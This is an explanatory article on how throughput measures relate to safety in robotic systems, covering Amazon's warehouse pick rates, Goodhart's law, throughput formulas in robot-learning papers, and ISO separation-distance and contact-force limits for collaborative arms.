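# How performance metrics shape safety in robotic systems

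## Robots, their safety limits and the measures used to judge them

Robots in warehouses, factories and hospitals do physical work that people used to do. Their owners mostly judge them by how much they do and how fast, using measures such as items moved per hour, seconds per task and staff minutes saved. Such measures are generally called throughput, the number of tasks or items a system successfully completes per unit of time. A throughput figure does not show how safe a system is. Amazon, American unions and a US Senate committee have argued for years over whether raising throughput also makes the work more dangerous.

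The most debated case is Amazon's robotic warehouses, where a wheeled robot called Hercules brings a rack of goods from the storage floor to a worker, the picker, who stands at a station. The picker takes out the item a customer has ordered, turns, and puts it in a bin. In an interview for Marketplace's *Amazon automation could be making some warehouse jobs more dangerous*, the investigative reporter Will Evans said that Amazon held pickers responsible for around 100 items an hour when they still walked the aisles, and for up to 400 once robots did the fetching. Four pickers later gave their own targets to the majority staff of the Senate's health and labour committee (HELP). According to the committee's *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), three named 350 items an hour and one named 450, which is one item every eight seconds.

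Amazon denies that it has quotas; in a 2020 letter to members of Congress, it wrote of "target performance expectations". Around 2021, the company ran an internal study, Project Elderwand, on how many picks a worker's lower back can withstand. The study team put the upper limit at 1,940 in a ten-hour shift, or about 216 an hour excluding two half-hour breaks. Pickers were averaging 2,398 a shift, or about 266 an hour. An Amazon witness later testified that, to their knowledge, the company had never enforced the limit.

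Even when the Hercules robot works without malfunctioning and brings the right rack on time all day, the person at the station can end up exceeding a limit that the company's own staff calculated.

### The kinds of robot

Hercules is a mobile warehouse robot, the largest group of robots discussed here. Infobae's *Amazon superó el millón de robots en sus depósitos* (2026) reports that Amazon has more than a million robots in total and more than 1.5 million employees. Hercules and the stronger Titan navigate by markers on the floor, and Amazon keeps them in areas that only authorised specialists may enter. A newer model, Proteus, is not confined to such areas. It moves around the site among people and relies on sensors to detect and avoid whatever is in front of it.

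Robot arms mostly stay in one place and move things within reach. Amazon's Robin lifts single packages with eight suction cups, and Cardinal stacks packages into wheeled carts. Vulcan, which has worked in Spokane and Hamburg since 2025, has force sensors that give it something like a sense of touch. A collaborative robot is an arm intended to work close to people without a fence. Its speed and the force it can exert matter more the closer a person stands.

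Hospital and care robots include carts that carry medicines, meals and linen along corridors, and machines that help lift, feed or dress people. They differ from other robots because the people they serve may be frail or confused, and often cannot step back when something goes wrong.

The last kind can overlap with the others because it is defined by how a robot decides what to do, not by its body. A traditional industrial arm repeats motions that a programmer wrote out. A growing number of robots instead run on a learned policy, a program that turns sensor readings into movements and that a computer derives from examples or trial and error. Many recent policies are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction ("put the cup on the shelf") into movements. Nobody has written down what a robot with a learned policy will do in each situation, so its behavior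 can't be checked line by line.

### Who judges a robot, and by what

A buyer wants to know what a robot returns for its price. Amazon expects its newest generation of warehouses to be about 25% more productive, and says one storage system, Sequoia, identifies and stores stock up to 75% faster. Both figures are the company's own. A hospital considering a delivery cart would more likely ask how many minutes of walking it saves nurses.

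The site manager has to keep goods moving through the whole building, and measures the flow of work through robots and people together. The Senate staff describe three measures that Amazon applies to workers at computer stations: the rate (tasks per hour), the "takt time" (time per task) and the time spent inactive. These can be very detailed. In an on-screen message, one manager told a worker that she had packed 262.54 boxes an hour since six that morning, which put her eighth out of 63.

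Developers measure the performance of the machine itself. For an arm, they usually use cycle time, the time a robot takes to complete one repetition of its task. For a mobile fleet, they may use travel time. Quartz's *Amazon now has 1 million robots* reports that DeepFleet, the AI model Amazon uses to coordinate its robot traffic, cuts travel time by 10%. Amazon designs, buys and runs its own robots, so it holds all three roles.

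Researchers who build learned policies most often report a success rate, the share of attempts in which the robot reaches the task goal, regardless of what happens on the way. A robot that grinds a cup along the cupboard door before getting it onto the shelf scores the same as one that lifts it cleanly. In *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, a survey of robots that handle objects over many steps, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) do not treat task success as direct evidence of safety. One reason is that unsafe behaviour can persist in runs that formally succeed. Another is that a robot can misread the scene early, look competent at every step, and cause damage when it makes contact several steps later.

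### Two kinds of limit

A safe operating limit is a bound on speed, force, distance, load or work rate beyond which the people responsible judge the risk of harm unacceptable. Project Elderwand's limit of 1,940 picks a shift, for example, is a bound on work rate. Setting such a limit takes considerable judgement. The study gave a range for the point at which the risk to the lower back exceeds the recommended level. The range began at 1,690 picks a shift, or about 188 an hour, and 1,940 is at its upper end. A more cautious team could have correctly chosen a lower limit from the same data.

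A capability limit is the boundary of the tasks and conditions that a robot can handle reliably. Amazon says Cardinal can handle packages of up to 50 pounds, a limit that is easy to check with a scale. The limits of a learned policy are much harder to find. Developers usually train these policies on successful demonstrations, which, as Kim and colleagues point out, rarely contain the states from which a robot would need to recover. A policy that has worked a thousand times may therefore fail when somebody has left a crate where the box should go.

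A robot can exceed its safety limit without exceeding its capability limit, and vice versa. An arm that swings at double speed and places every box correctly is well within its capability, but it may no longer be able to stop before it reaches a person. A slow, weak arm that fumbles an unfamiliar bottle has exceeded its capability limit but may hurt nobody. The two limits also interact, because a task that the robot cannot do reliably quickly becomes unsafe if the load is heavy or the robot is in contact with a human body.

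### Three routes to harm

The most familiar harm from robots is physical, as when a robot strikes someone, traps a hand, or drops what it is carrying. Most robot safety engineering addresses this kind of harm. Fences and restricted floors keep people out of reach. Where people and robots share a space, designers add a protective stop, in which a safety function halts the robot, for example when a person comes too close. Contact tasks are harder to make safe because the robot has to touch something to do its job. Kim and colleagues stress that a brief overload of force can do damage that later correction cannot undo.

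Robots that set the pace of work can harm workers without touching them. Brad Greenwood, a business professor at George Mason University, warns that collaborative robots can "dictate the pace of work", as IBTimes UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots* (2026) reports. He co-authored a study that found fewer severe injuries at Amazon's robotic sites than at its conventional ones, but more of the less severe kind, such as strains. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025) cites online posts in which workers called the job "not physically exhausting", though some reported pick rates two or three times as high as at older sites. Those posts are unverified, and IBTimes UK notes that the study does not show that any particular robot caused an injury. Amazon keeps Hercules off the floor where pickers stand, which nearly rules out collisions between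 them but does not protect pickers from strains caused by a fast pace.

The remaining way a robot can cause harm is by doing a care task too fast, too late or wrongly for the person who depends on it. A feeding arm might offer the next spoonful before the person has swallowed, or a cart might deliver a painkiller an hour late. Both failures can cause harm without a collision. Stopping, the standard remedy, can also do harm, and may be the worst thing a machine can do while it is holding part of a patient's weight.

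The distinction between these harms matters because a safeguard or statistic that suits one can miss another completely. Lost workdays are a reasonable way to count broken bones, but the George Mason article points out that they are a poor measure of chronic strain, since a worker with a sore shoulder may move to light duties and never miss a day.

### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart published an article on monetary policy in the United Kingdom, where officials hoped to steer the economy using figures that had moved with it in the past. He wrote that any such statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the best-known version in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

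This can happen even when the measurement is accurate. Suppose the scanner correctly counts every item in a picker's hourly rate. As long as nobody is trying to raise the number, a high rate probably means that the station works well. The racks arrive promptly, and the goods sit in what Amazon calls the power zone, between mid-thigh and mid-chest, so the worker neither squats nor reaches overhead. Once workers can be disciplined over their rate, they have a reason to speed up. They can't redesign the station, but they can twist instead of stepping, or grab a heavy box one-handed. Evans described pickers taking "safety shortcuts" to keep up, and the Senate staff concluded that the speeds Amazon requires make its own safety policies difficult to follow. The item count is still accurate, but a high rate is no longer a sign of a well-run station.

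Something similar can happen in a robot, without fear or fatigue. If developers select policies by items per hour, a policy that passes a little closer to people or grips a little harder will win whenever this saves time, unless another rule excludes it. This happens because the score leaves out the added risk, not because the algorithm favors risk itself.

Targets can still be useful despite Goodhart's law. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) describe the failure as a matter of degree, in which a metric that can improve a system is used so heavily that further optimisation is ineffective or harmful. The early gains may come without any loss of safety, as when a fleet delivers more racks because it spends less time stuck in robot traffic.

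### Does a speed measure make a robot unsafe?

A performance metric such as picks per hour does not seem to affect a robot's safety by itself, because it does not control the machinery. The claim to test is that safety depends on whether somebody enforces the limits independently of the score, so that a better score can never lead to a looser limit.

Engineers can place a control layer between the learned policy and the motors to cap the contact force, whatever the policy commands. They can then optimize the policy for speed within that cap. Kim and colleagues review several such designs and find two weaknesses. The safety guarantees are conditional because they usually rely on simplified models of how objects touch and slip. An overcautious layer can also halt the task, which gives the people responsible for output a reason to loosen it.

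In Project Elderwand, by contrast, whether the limit survived depended partly on output. The team proposed enforcing the limit with software that would stop assigning picks to anyone who went too fast and show an instruction to take a break. But its plan for a small first trial tied success to "the extent of the disruption to operational metrics" and to any negative effect on workers or customers.

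Amazon gives a different account in its reply to the Senate report. It says the pilot tested whether forced breaks slowed the work and affected rates of muscle and joint injury, and that the breaks proved ineffective. Its witness had testified that the software could not enforce the upper limit for technical reasons. That may well be true, but if the limit was not enforced, the pilot could show very little about whether it would have protected anyone. The planning document also warned that the trial would be too small to validate an effect on injuries. As the Senate staff point out, Amazon could have lowered the hourly targets without new software. The staff's case is also limited, because they obtained only one report from the project and do not know what the trial measured.

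There is also some evidence from inside Amazon that a faster pace need not mean more injuries. In 2020 another internal team, Project Soteria, estimated that the pick rate could rise from 282 to 341 an hour with no change in injuries if the company made other significant policy changes. Both rates are far above Elderwand's 216. The estimate deserves some caution because, according to Senate staff, Amazon's leadership had redirected the project towards maximizing output without adding injuries. But it fits the view that the conditions around a speed target matter as much as the target.

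The claim could be wrong. Injuries might rise with output targets even where an independent limit stays in place, perhaps because the limit addresses a different hazard. For example, a cap on a robot arm's force does not prevent back injuries in pickers. Or a company might drop its targets and find that the injuries continue, in which case the cause would be repeating one movement two thousand times a day.

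## How throughput is calculated and what it leaves out

Staying within a safety limit usually reduces a robot's output. The size of the measured reduction depends on the throughput formula, and engineers and researchers use at least four.

### Four formulas

The plainest measure is successes per hour:

$$\text{successes per hour}=\frac{\text{tasks completed successfully}}{\text{hours of operation}}$$

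Throughput is the number of successful attempts divided by the time taken, so a failed attempt lowers it by adding time without adding a success. It also depends on which hours the evaluator counts. If a robot stands still for ten minutes of every hour and the evaluator counts all the time, its throughput is a sixth lower than that of an otherwise identical robot that never stops. If the evaluator counts only the time spent moving, the two robots have the same throughput.

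Mean picks per hour comes from research on robots that take objects out of bins. Jeffrey Mahler and colleagues used it in 2019 to evaluate Dex-Net, a system for choosing grasps.

$$\text{mean picks per hour}=\text{attempts per hour}\times\text{success rate}$$

When measured over the same hours, this equals successes per hour, with each pick counted as a task. Writing it as a product makes it clearer that a team can make up for a lower success rate by making more attempts.

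Throughput-with-regret is the main measure in *SAIL* (2025), a paper on making robots work faster than the people who demonstrated the task to them. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PaceVLA*, give a formula equivalent to this one:

$$\text{throughput-with-regret}=\frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{\text{successes}}\frac{1}{t}-\frac{F}{L}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of attempts and $F$ is the number that fail. Time is measured in control steps, the short intervals in which the robot receives its commands. A successful attempt takes $t$ steps, and the evaluator ends any attempt that reaches the limit of $L$ steps and counts it as a failure. A quick success therefore contributes more to throughput than a slow one, while every failure carries the same penalty.

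The penalty for failure can be very small. Suppose the limit is 300 steps. A steady policy that always succeeds in 100 steps scores 0.0100, while a hasty one that succeeds 60% of the time in 50 steps scores 0.0107. The hasty policy scores slightly higher even though it needs 250 steps per success, because each failure uses the full 300 steps. Jeon and colleagues make the same criticism and add a measure called effective speedup, which compares two policies' steps per success and counts each failure as taking the full time limit. The hasty policy's effective speedup is 0.4, so it completes 60% fewer tasks in the same time.

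The two scores also give conflicting results for real policies. In a simulated kitchen, Jeon and colleagues sped up a policy by merging its movement commands in pairs. On pick-and-place tasks, the policy's throughput-with-regret rose by about 40%, but its effective speedup was only 0.87.

Factories have a broader measure, overall equipment effectiveness (OEE), which the Japanese engineer Seiichi Nakajima popularised in the 1980s. It compares a machine's good output with what the machine would make at its ideal speed for the whole scheduled shift:

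$$\text{OEE}=\underbrace{\frac{\text{run time}}{\text{planned time}}}_{\text{availability}}\times\underbrace{\frac{\text{ideal cycle time}\times\text{items made}}{\text{run time}}}_{\text{performance}}\times\underbrace{\frac{\text{good items}}{\text{items made}}}_{\text{quality}}$$

Run time and items made cancel out, so the score is the ideal cycle time multiplied by the number of good items and divided by the planned time. Anything that reduces the number of good items in a shift lowers the score.

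| Event | Successes or mean picks per hour | Throughput-with-regret | Equipment effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | Adds no success and uses up its own time | Subtracts the same amount whatever happened | Lowers quality if it spoils an item, performance if it only wastes time |
| Protective stop | Lost time, if the clock keeps running | Lengthens the attempt, or turns it into a failure | Lowers availability if long, performance if short |
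| Slowdown | Fewer attempts in the hour | A smaller reward for each success | Lowers performance |
| Help request | Lost time, then a success or a failure depending on the evaluator's rule | A longer attempt or a failure, again depending on the rule | Waiting lowers availability or performance |

### The price of a stop and of a call for help

For example, a robot arm is scheduled for an eight-hour shift, with an ideal cycle time of 30 seconds per item. People walking past it trigger protective stops that take up 24 minutes. In the other 456 minutes it makes 800 items, 760 of them good. Availability is 95%, performance 87.7% and quality 95%, for an overall score of 79.2%. Without the stops, at the same pace, the arm would make 842 items, about 800 of them good, and score 83.3%.

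The formula counts the stops as lost output, just as it would a jammed conveyor. Moving the walkway away from the arm could recover those four points and would make the site safer, but shrinking the zone that the sensor monitors would also recover them and might make the site more dangerous.

Help requests, in which a robot stops and hands the task to a person, are harder to classify because evaluators can reasonably count the result as a success or a failure. *Mulligan* (Ankile, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studied a related case, in which an operator watches a robot and takes over when its policy goes wrong. Robot and operator together completed 98% of these supervised attempts. The paper measured the policy's success separately, in attempts without any intervention. A buyer who saw only the 98% would not know how often the operator had stepped in, and none of the four formulas includes the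 operator's labour.

### A faster robot with more failures

Robot A makes 60 attempts an hour and succeeds in 90% of them, which gives 54 successes and 6 failures. Robot B makes 80 attempts an hour and succeeds in 80% of them, which gives 64 successes and 16 failures. B has 19% more successes than A but almost three times as many failures. If B's success rate fell to 67.5%, it would still match A's 54 successes an hour, but it would fail 26 times an hour.

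If 1 failure in 20 is hazardous, for example because a heavy item falls where somebody may be standing, A produces 0.3 hazards an hour and B produces 0.8. A person who works beside the robot for eight hours is exposed to 2.4 hazards with A and 6.4 with B.

B produces more hazards per success, which may be the better measure for a manager with a fixed amount of work, since B finishes sooner. A has one hazard for every 180 successes, and B has one for every 80. On an order of 5,400 items, A would take 100 hours and produce 30 hazards, while B would take a little over 84 hours and produce about 67.

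The share of 1 in 20 is invented and may differ between the robots. B would have as many hazardous failures per hour as A if only 1 in 53 of its failures were hazardous. But the share could be higher for B, since an object that slips out of a faster gripper may travel further and hit harder. The example also leaves out hazards in successful attempts, which a safe success rate would account for.

### How robot-learning laboratories use throughput

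In November 2025 the robotics company Physical Intelligence introduced a vision-language-action model that improves by practising on real robots. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) reports the model's successful tasks per hour and its success rate. Human raters watched each attempt and judged its quality, and the researchers combined those judgements into a single label of success or failure.

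They tested the model on two-armed robots. The simplest task was to take a T-shirt or a pair of shorts from a basket, fold it and stack it within 200 seconds. A harder laundry task covered 11 kinds of item, and they measured it on one of the most difficult, a button-up shirt, with a 500-second limit. The robots also had 200 seconds to make a double espresso on a commercial machine, and 600 seconds to fold a cardboard box, label it and stack it in a crate.

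The model learned from demonstrations, its own attempts and corrections by human operators. During practice, it lost one point for every time step and received a large fixed penalty for each failed attempt, so the scoring rewarded speed as well as reliability.

Practice more than doubled throughput on the diverse laundry and espresso tasks and roughly halved the failure rate. The final success rate was above 90% on every task except diverse laundry. For T-shirts, the success rate was already close to its maximum, but throughput still rose by 50% over two rounds of practice. Box assembly got worse after the first round, then reached twice its original throughput after the second.

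The results show that speed and reliability can improve together, at least by these measures, but they provide little information about harm. The espresso task comes closest to measuring it, because dropping the filter holder or spilling the coffee counts as a failure. But every failure carries the same penalty, so spilling hot coffee is penalized no more than running out of time. In box assembly, most failures were timeouts, which probably didn't injure anyone.

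*ALOE* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same measure, successful completions per hour, for a robot that packs smartphones. Its training data also includes "safety-driven truncations", which are attempts cut short for safety reasons. The number of these per hour would be a useful safety figure to report beside the throughput.

Developers also publish endurance figures. Physical Intelligence ran its model making espresso for 13 hours straight, and folding unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. Those runs are good evidence that the system doesn't often get stuck. A buyer would still need to know how many failures and human interventions there were during the 13 hours, and what happened in each.

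### When going faster delivers less

People who steer a robot remotely to record demonstrations usually move it slowly to avoid mistakes, and robots that learn from them tend to move just as slowly. Several papers from late 2026 try to speed these robots up. The main difficulty is that robots fail more often when they move faster.

Chen (2026), in *Same Path, Less Time*, worked out how far the success rate can fall before speeding up stops paying. Let $P_1$ be the success rate at normal speed and $T_1$ the average length of an attempt, failures included. At the higher speed the success rate is $P_r$, a success takes $T_s$ and a failure takes $T_f$. Throughput is the success rate divided by the average length of an attempt, so going faster pays only if

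$$\frac{P_r}{P_rT_s+(1-P_r)T_f}>\frac{P_1}{T_1}$$

Solving for $P_r$ gives the break-even success rate:

$$P_r>P^*=\frac{P_1T_f}{T_1+P_1(T_f-T_s)}$$

Suppose a robot succeeds in 100 steps on 95% of its attempts and times out at 300 steps on the rest, so its average attempt lasts 110 steps. A faster setting cuts successful attempts to 60 steps but leaves the time limit unchanged. Throughput then falls only if the success rate drops below about 84%.

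If the robot drops the object and moves straight on to the next one, so that a failure takes no longer than a success at either speed, the break-even rate falls to 57%. Frequent drops therefore reduce throughput far less than frequently getting stuck does, though a drop is probably the more dangerous failure.

Chen tested the idea in simulation on an earlier Physical Intelligence model. On one set of tasks, running 1.5 times as fast raised output from 8.30 to 10.48 successes per 1,000 steps, but at double speed output fell to 8.02. The success rate at double speed was 83%, just under the break-even rate of 84.1%. The break-even rate was that high because each timeout took as much time as three or four successes. Chen points out that the formula is an accounting identity, so it explains the result but cannot predict which speed will work.

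Chen's method keeps the arm at normal speed while the gripper opens or closes. Without that rule, success on two sets of tasks fell from 93.5% to 86%. In one run, the arm sped up while the fingers were still closing, and the grasp slipped. Across all four sets of tasks, the full method had a third higher throughput than the best alternative with the same 95% success rate.

In *RePace*, Lee, Jeon and colleagues (2026) speed up recorded demonstrations before training. In their simulated comparison, an existing method called VOLT had the shortest successful attempts, at 87 steps against 151 for the original policy, but also the lowest success rate, at 79% against 97%. Its effective speedup was 0.889, meaning it was slower overall than the original policy. Their own method set a speed for each part of the movement, kept success at 92% and reached an effective speedup of 1.257.

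Jeon and colleagues also compared two versions of a policy on a real humanoid robot, which turned packages from a conveyor so that their labels faced the right way. The original policy handled 3.6 packages a minute successfully, with a success rate of 86%. Merging commands in pairs raised throughput to 4.2 a minute but lowered the success rate to 72%. Dividing throughput by the success rate gives the number of attempts, and subtracting the successes gives the failures, about 35 an hour for the original policy and 98 for the faster one. Much like Robot B, the robot running the faster policy produced 17% more but failed almost three times as often.

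The researchers' own method, which slows the robot for delicate parts of the task, handled 6.3 packages a minute at 94% success, which works out to about 24 failures an hour. The original policy had more failures an hour at little more than half the output. The test used only 50 packages per method, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

### The case for throughput

These experiments give reasons to use throughput as well as to criticise it. A good throughput measure penalises carelessness that wastes time. Throughput revealed VOLT's weakness, which completion time alone would have hidden, and it led Chen to choose 1.5 times normal speed over double speed. If somebody has to stop the line to clear up a dropped package, the next hour's count will be lower.

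Throughput also matches what a buyer pays for. A warehouse earns money by shipping packages, so a robot with a 99% success rate is of little use if it handles only five an hour. Buyers can check throughput themselves with a counter and a clock, but a claim about safety is much harder to check.

The argument weakens when the time a robot loses doesn't reflect the harm it causes. A robot that bruises someone's hand may lose only two seconds, while one that halts cautiously as a child wanders past may lose two minutes. The robot that caused the bruise will then have the higher throughput.

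### Force and contact

The papers on faster execution mainly report success rates, completion times and throughput scores, none of which records contact force or counts collisions. Some also measure smoothness. *SAIL* includes a score based on jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, and Chen reports the jerk in the commands sent to the arm. A smoother arm is probably gentler on its load, but jerk does not measure how hard the arm would hit an obstacle.

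Speeding up a robot can change how much force it applies, which a success rate doesn't measure. When Jeon and colleagues merged commands, each one covered a larger movement, and the simulated arm could fall short at its default setting. They tried position gains of 150, 300 and 600 for the accelerated policies and chose one for each task, while one of the original policies kept the default of 150. A higher gain makes an arm push harder against anything that blocks it from its commanded position, but in a simulation with nobody in the way, the only visible effect is better tracking.

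*ContactRL* (2025), which describes a method for training robots that come into contact with people, shows how much a time-based score can miss. When the reward covered only reaching the target, contact force exceeded 50 newtons, roughly the weight of a five-kilogram object, in 52% of runs. Adding a reward for low force cut this to 13% and left completion time unchanged, so comparing the two policies by speed would not have revealed the improvement. With further rewards for smooth motion and a gentler approach, the rate fell to 0.2% and the robot achieved its fastest safe completion time. The experiment varied the reward, not the speed, so it doesn't establish how force would change if a team ran a finished policy faster.

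A success rate can fail to show even a force problem that triggers a safety stop. *URF* (2026) compares controllers for a robot that presses along a line on a rigid surface. In every trial of one existing method, the force repeatedly dropped almost to zero and climbed towards 50 newtons until the robot's safety stop cut in. The method's success rate was zero, as it would have been if the robot had never touched the surface.

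*RoboPace* (2026) uses a learned predictor to mark the points in a planned movement where contact matters, limits the arm's speed there, and otherwise lets it move as fast as its joints allow. This seems a sensible way to save time without hitting things harder, but the arm will not slow down for contact the predictor misses, which could include a hand reaching into the workspace.

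## How higher speed uses up the safety margin

A robot arm can work near people without a fence if it stops before it reaches them or cannot hit them hard enough to injure them. Engineers call the first method speed and separation monitoring and the second power and force limiting. A faster arm needs more room to stop and hits harder, so both methods cap its speed. If somebody raises the speed and changes nothing else, the arm may still run for months without touching anyone, because people rarely approach it in the worst possible way.

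### The standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes the main rules for industrial robots as ISO 10218. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the finished installation, or cell, including the gripper and the sensors around it. ISO published the current edition of Part 2 in February 2025, according to its catalogue entry, *Robotics* (2025).

Until then, the detailed rules for collaborative robots were in a separate 2016 technical specification, ISO/TS 15066. ISO 10218-2 now contains this material, according to IBF Solutions, a machine-safety company, and The Robot Report, a trade publication. ISO has not withdrawn the old specification, though. Its catalogue entry, *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), still lists it as published but due for revision. ISO warned in the specification that the force limits would probably change in later editions.

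A third standard, ISO 13855, gives the speeds at which designers should assume people approach a machine. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024) replaced the 2010 edition in November 2024, though recent robotics research still cites the older one. The British version, BSI's *Safety of machinery* (2024), does not cover people who run, jump or fall towards the machine.

ISO 10218-2 excludes medical and healthcare uses, robots that lift people, and service robots that the public can reach. It also doesn't cover the driving hazards of an arm mounted on a mobile platform. The formulas below therefore apply mainly to arms that stay in one place in a factory or warehouse.

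### The distance an arm needs to stop

The protective separation distance is the smallest distance between person and robot at which the robot can still stop before contact. In a typical cell, a laser scanner monitors an area around the arm, called the protective field, and triggers a protective stop when a person enters it. The edge of the field must be at least the protective separation distance from the arm.

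Suppose the arm is moving towards a person at speed $v$ while the person walks towards it at speed $v_h$. For a short reaction time $t_r$, the scanner and controller are still responding and the brakes have not engaged. The arm travels $v\,t_r$ in that time, and the person walks $v_h t_r$. The brakes then slow the arm at a constant rate $a$, which takes $v/a$ seconds. While braking, the arm covers another $v^2/(2a)$ and the person walks another $v_h v/a$. Designers add an allowance $C$ for measurement error and for how far a hand can reach into the field before the scanner notices it. The field's radius $R$ must cover the total:

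$$R\ge v\,t_r+v_h\left(t_r+\frac{v}{a}\right)+\frac{v^2}{2a}+C$$

Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026) use this form of the requirement in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, with $v_h$ set to 1.6 m/s, the worst-case walking speed in ISO 13855. The table combines that speed with invented values for reaction time (0.2 s), braking deceleration (5 m/s²) and the allowance (0.2 m).

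| Part of the distance | Arm at 1 m/s | Arm at 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Arm's travel before the brakes engage | 0.20 m | 0.40 m |
| Person's walk before the brakes engage | 0.32 m | 0.32 m |
| Person's walk while the arm brakes | 0.32 m | 0.64 m |
| Arm's braking distance | 0.10 m | 0.40 m |
| Allowance | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Field required | 1.14 m | 1.96 m |

Doubling the speed adds 0.82 m to the required distance. The braking distance quadruples, but at 2 m/s the largest part of the total is the distance the person walks while the arm brakes.

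Suppose the site doubles the arm's speed and leaves the field at 1.14 m. If a person walks in and keeps going, the arm is still moving at about 1.4 m/s when it hits them, which is faster than it ever moved at the original setting. If the person stops at the edge of the field, the arm stops within 0.8 m, 34 cm short of them. Most intrusions probably end more like the second case, so a record with no collisions is weak evidence that the field is large enough.

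A quicker sensor can't make up the shortfall, because even with a reaction time of zero, the arm would need 1.24 m at 2 m/s. Stronger brakes could, but they would have to slow the arm at almost 24 m/s², nearly five times the original rate. The distance needed also depends on the assumed walking speed. If somebody ran toward the arm at 3 m/s, the distance needed at the arm's original speed would grow from 1.14 m to 1.70 m.

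Engineers can also solve the inequality for the highest speed allowed at a measured distance $S$. In the same symbols, Tonola, Faroni and colleagues (2025), in *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications*, give an equivalent of

$$v_{\max}=\sqrt{v_h^2+(a\,t_r)^2+2a(S-C)}-a\,t_r-v_h$$

With the values in the table, the arm may move at 2 m/s when the person is 1.96 m away but must stand still once they are within 0.52 m. A controller that measures the distance continuously can adjust the speed to match. In *On Using Neural Networks to Learn Safety Speed Reduction in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Faroni, Spanò and colleagues (2025) note that many real cells are cruder, using fixed zones or sensors that detect only whether somebody is there. In their laboratory cell, the arm stopped when the operator came within 0.6 m, sped up in steps as they moved away, and returned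 to full speed beyond 1.6 m.

### The speed at which contact is acceptable

Under power and force limiting, a moving arm may touch a person as long as the force stays below a limit for the part of the body it hits. The calculation treats that body part as a spring with stiffness $k$. On impact, the spring compresses until the arm and the body part are moving together. At that moment, the spring has absorbed all the energy of their relative motion, and the force is at its highest.

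A spring that may carry at most a force $F_{\max}$ can absorb an energy of $F_{\max}^2/(2k)$. Setting this equal to the energy of the relative motion gives the speed limit that Tonola and colleagues use:

$$v_{\max}=\frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{k}}\sqrt{\frac{1}{m_r}+\frac{1}{m_h}}$$

Here $m_r$ is the effective mass of the arm, meaning the mass the person would feel at the point of contact, and $m_h$ is the effective mass of the body part. The limit is lower for body parts that tolerate less force. It is also lower for stiffer body parts, such as bony areas, because the arm has to slow down over a shorter distance.

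The masses matter because a light body part can move out of the way. Suppose that $F_{\max}$ is 150 newtons, $k$ is 30,000 newtons per metre and the arm's effective mass is 10 kg. These invented values stay fixed so that only the body part's effective mass changes. If the arm hits a trunk with an effective mass of 40 kg, the speed limit is 0.31 m/s. If it hits a free hand with an effective mass of 0.5 kg, the limit is about 1.25 m/s. A hand trapped against a table can't move away, so it behaves like a very heavy object and the limit drops to 0.27 m/s. ISO/TS 15066 has separate limits for brief impacts and for contact that traps or presses on the body.

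Changing the gripper can therefore make a previously acceptable speed too high. If a larger gripper lets the arm carry two items at once but raises its effective mass to 20 kg, the limit for the trunk falls from 0.31 to 0.24 m/s, and the site has to run each trip more slowly.

In this model, peak force is proportional to speed, so an arm that produces 150 newtons at its current speed would produce 300 at double that speed. The formula doesn't account for the shape of the contact surface, and a sharp edge can cut someone at a force that would be harmless from a padded surface.

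### Large fields, small fields and lost output

An arm that keeps the required distance can lose output by stopping often or by moving slowly. Bajrami and colleagues argue that this trade-off matters more on the shop floor than any excess caution in the formula. A large field lets the arm move fast, but it may extend into an aisle, where passers-by trigger stops. A small field avoids most of those stops, but the arm must move more slowly or brake harder. Arms carrying heavy loads often cannot brake harder, because doing so would strain the drive, the fixture or the workpiece.

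Suppose the arm from the distance example spends 20 seconds of each cycle gripping and waiting, and 10 seconds moving at 2 m/s. A busy aisle runs past the cell, and each protective stop delays the arm by 12 seconds.

| Speed | Field required | Cycle time | Stops per hour | Items per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 1.14 m | 40 s | 6 | 88 |
| 1.5 m/s | 1.53 m | 33 s | 15 | 103 |
| 2 m/s | 1.96 m | 30 s | 60 | 96 |

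The middle setting produces the most. If the aisle were quiet and the largest field caused only 10 stops an hour, the fastest setting would produce the most, with 116 items. The most productive setting therefore depends on how many people walk past, which nobody knows when they design the cell. All three settings satisfy the separation requirement, so a manager can choose between them on output alone.

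Integrators, the firms that design and install robot cells, often see safety standards as a burden. In a 2025 survey of German integrators by Bauernhansl, Huber and Kraus, reported by Bajrami and colleagues, 75% said the standards limit what collaborative robots can achieve. Respondents named ISO/TS 15066 most often, at 45.8%. Of the implementation problems they reported, 43.8% related directly to the risk assessment, which they found slow and largely subjective.

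The survey is good evidence that integrators are frustrated, but it can't show that the limits are too strict, because even a limit that prevents injuries would reduce performance. Integrators also have a commercial interest in faster robot cells because they sell them. Their complaint about subjectivity still deserves attention, since two competent assessors could give the same cell different fields. Better data might help them agree.

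### A trial in two production cells

Bajrami and colleagues, most of them at the Fraunhofer Institute for Manufacturing Engineering and Automation, tried to collect that data. They mounted a depth camera at each cell and tracked people's positions over several production shifts. Their software also classified each person's activity to distinguish people working at the cell from those passing by.

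The team then listed the fields that would fit the cell's layout and calculated the highest speed that each one allowed under the separation formula. They replayed the recorded movements against every candidate and counted the stops it would have caused. The method recommends the field with the lowest total cost:

$$\text{cost of a field}=c_s\lambda+c_p\left(1-\frac{v}{v_{\text{nom}}}\right)$$

Here $\lambda$ is the rate of stops, $v$ is the speed the field allows and $v_{\text{nom}}$ is the arm's normal speed. The weights $c_s$ and $c_p$ convert stops and slow running into lost cycle time. Every candidate is tested on the same recorded traffic, so a busy shift can't favour one over another.

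The camera has no connection to the robot's controls. A safety engineer reviews its recommendation, and any change goes through the usual acceptance procedure. If the camera misjudges where people walk, its recommendation may be poor, but the scanner will still stop the arm. Both companies required this separation before allowing the camera into a working cell.

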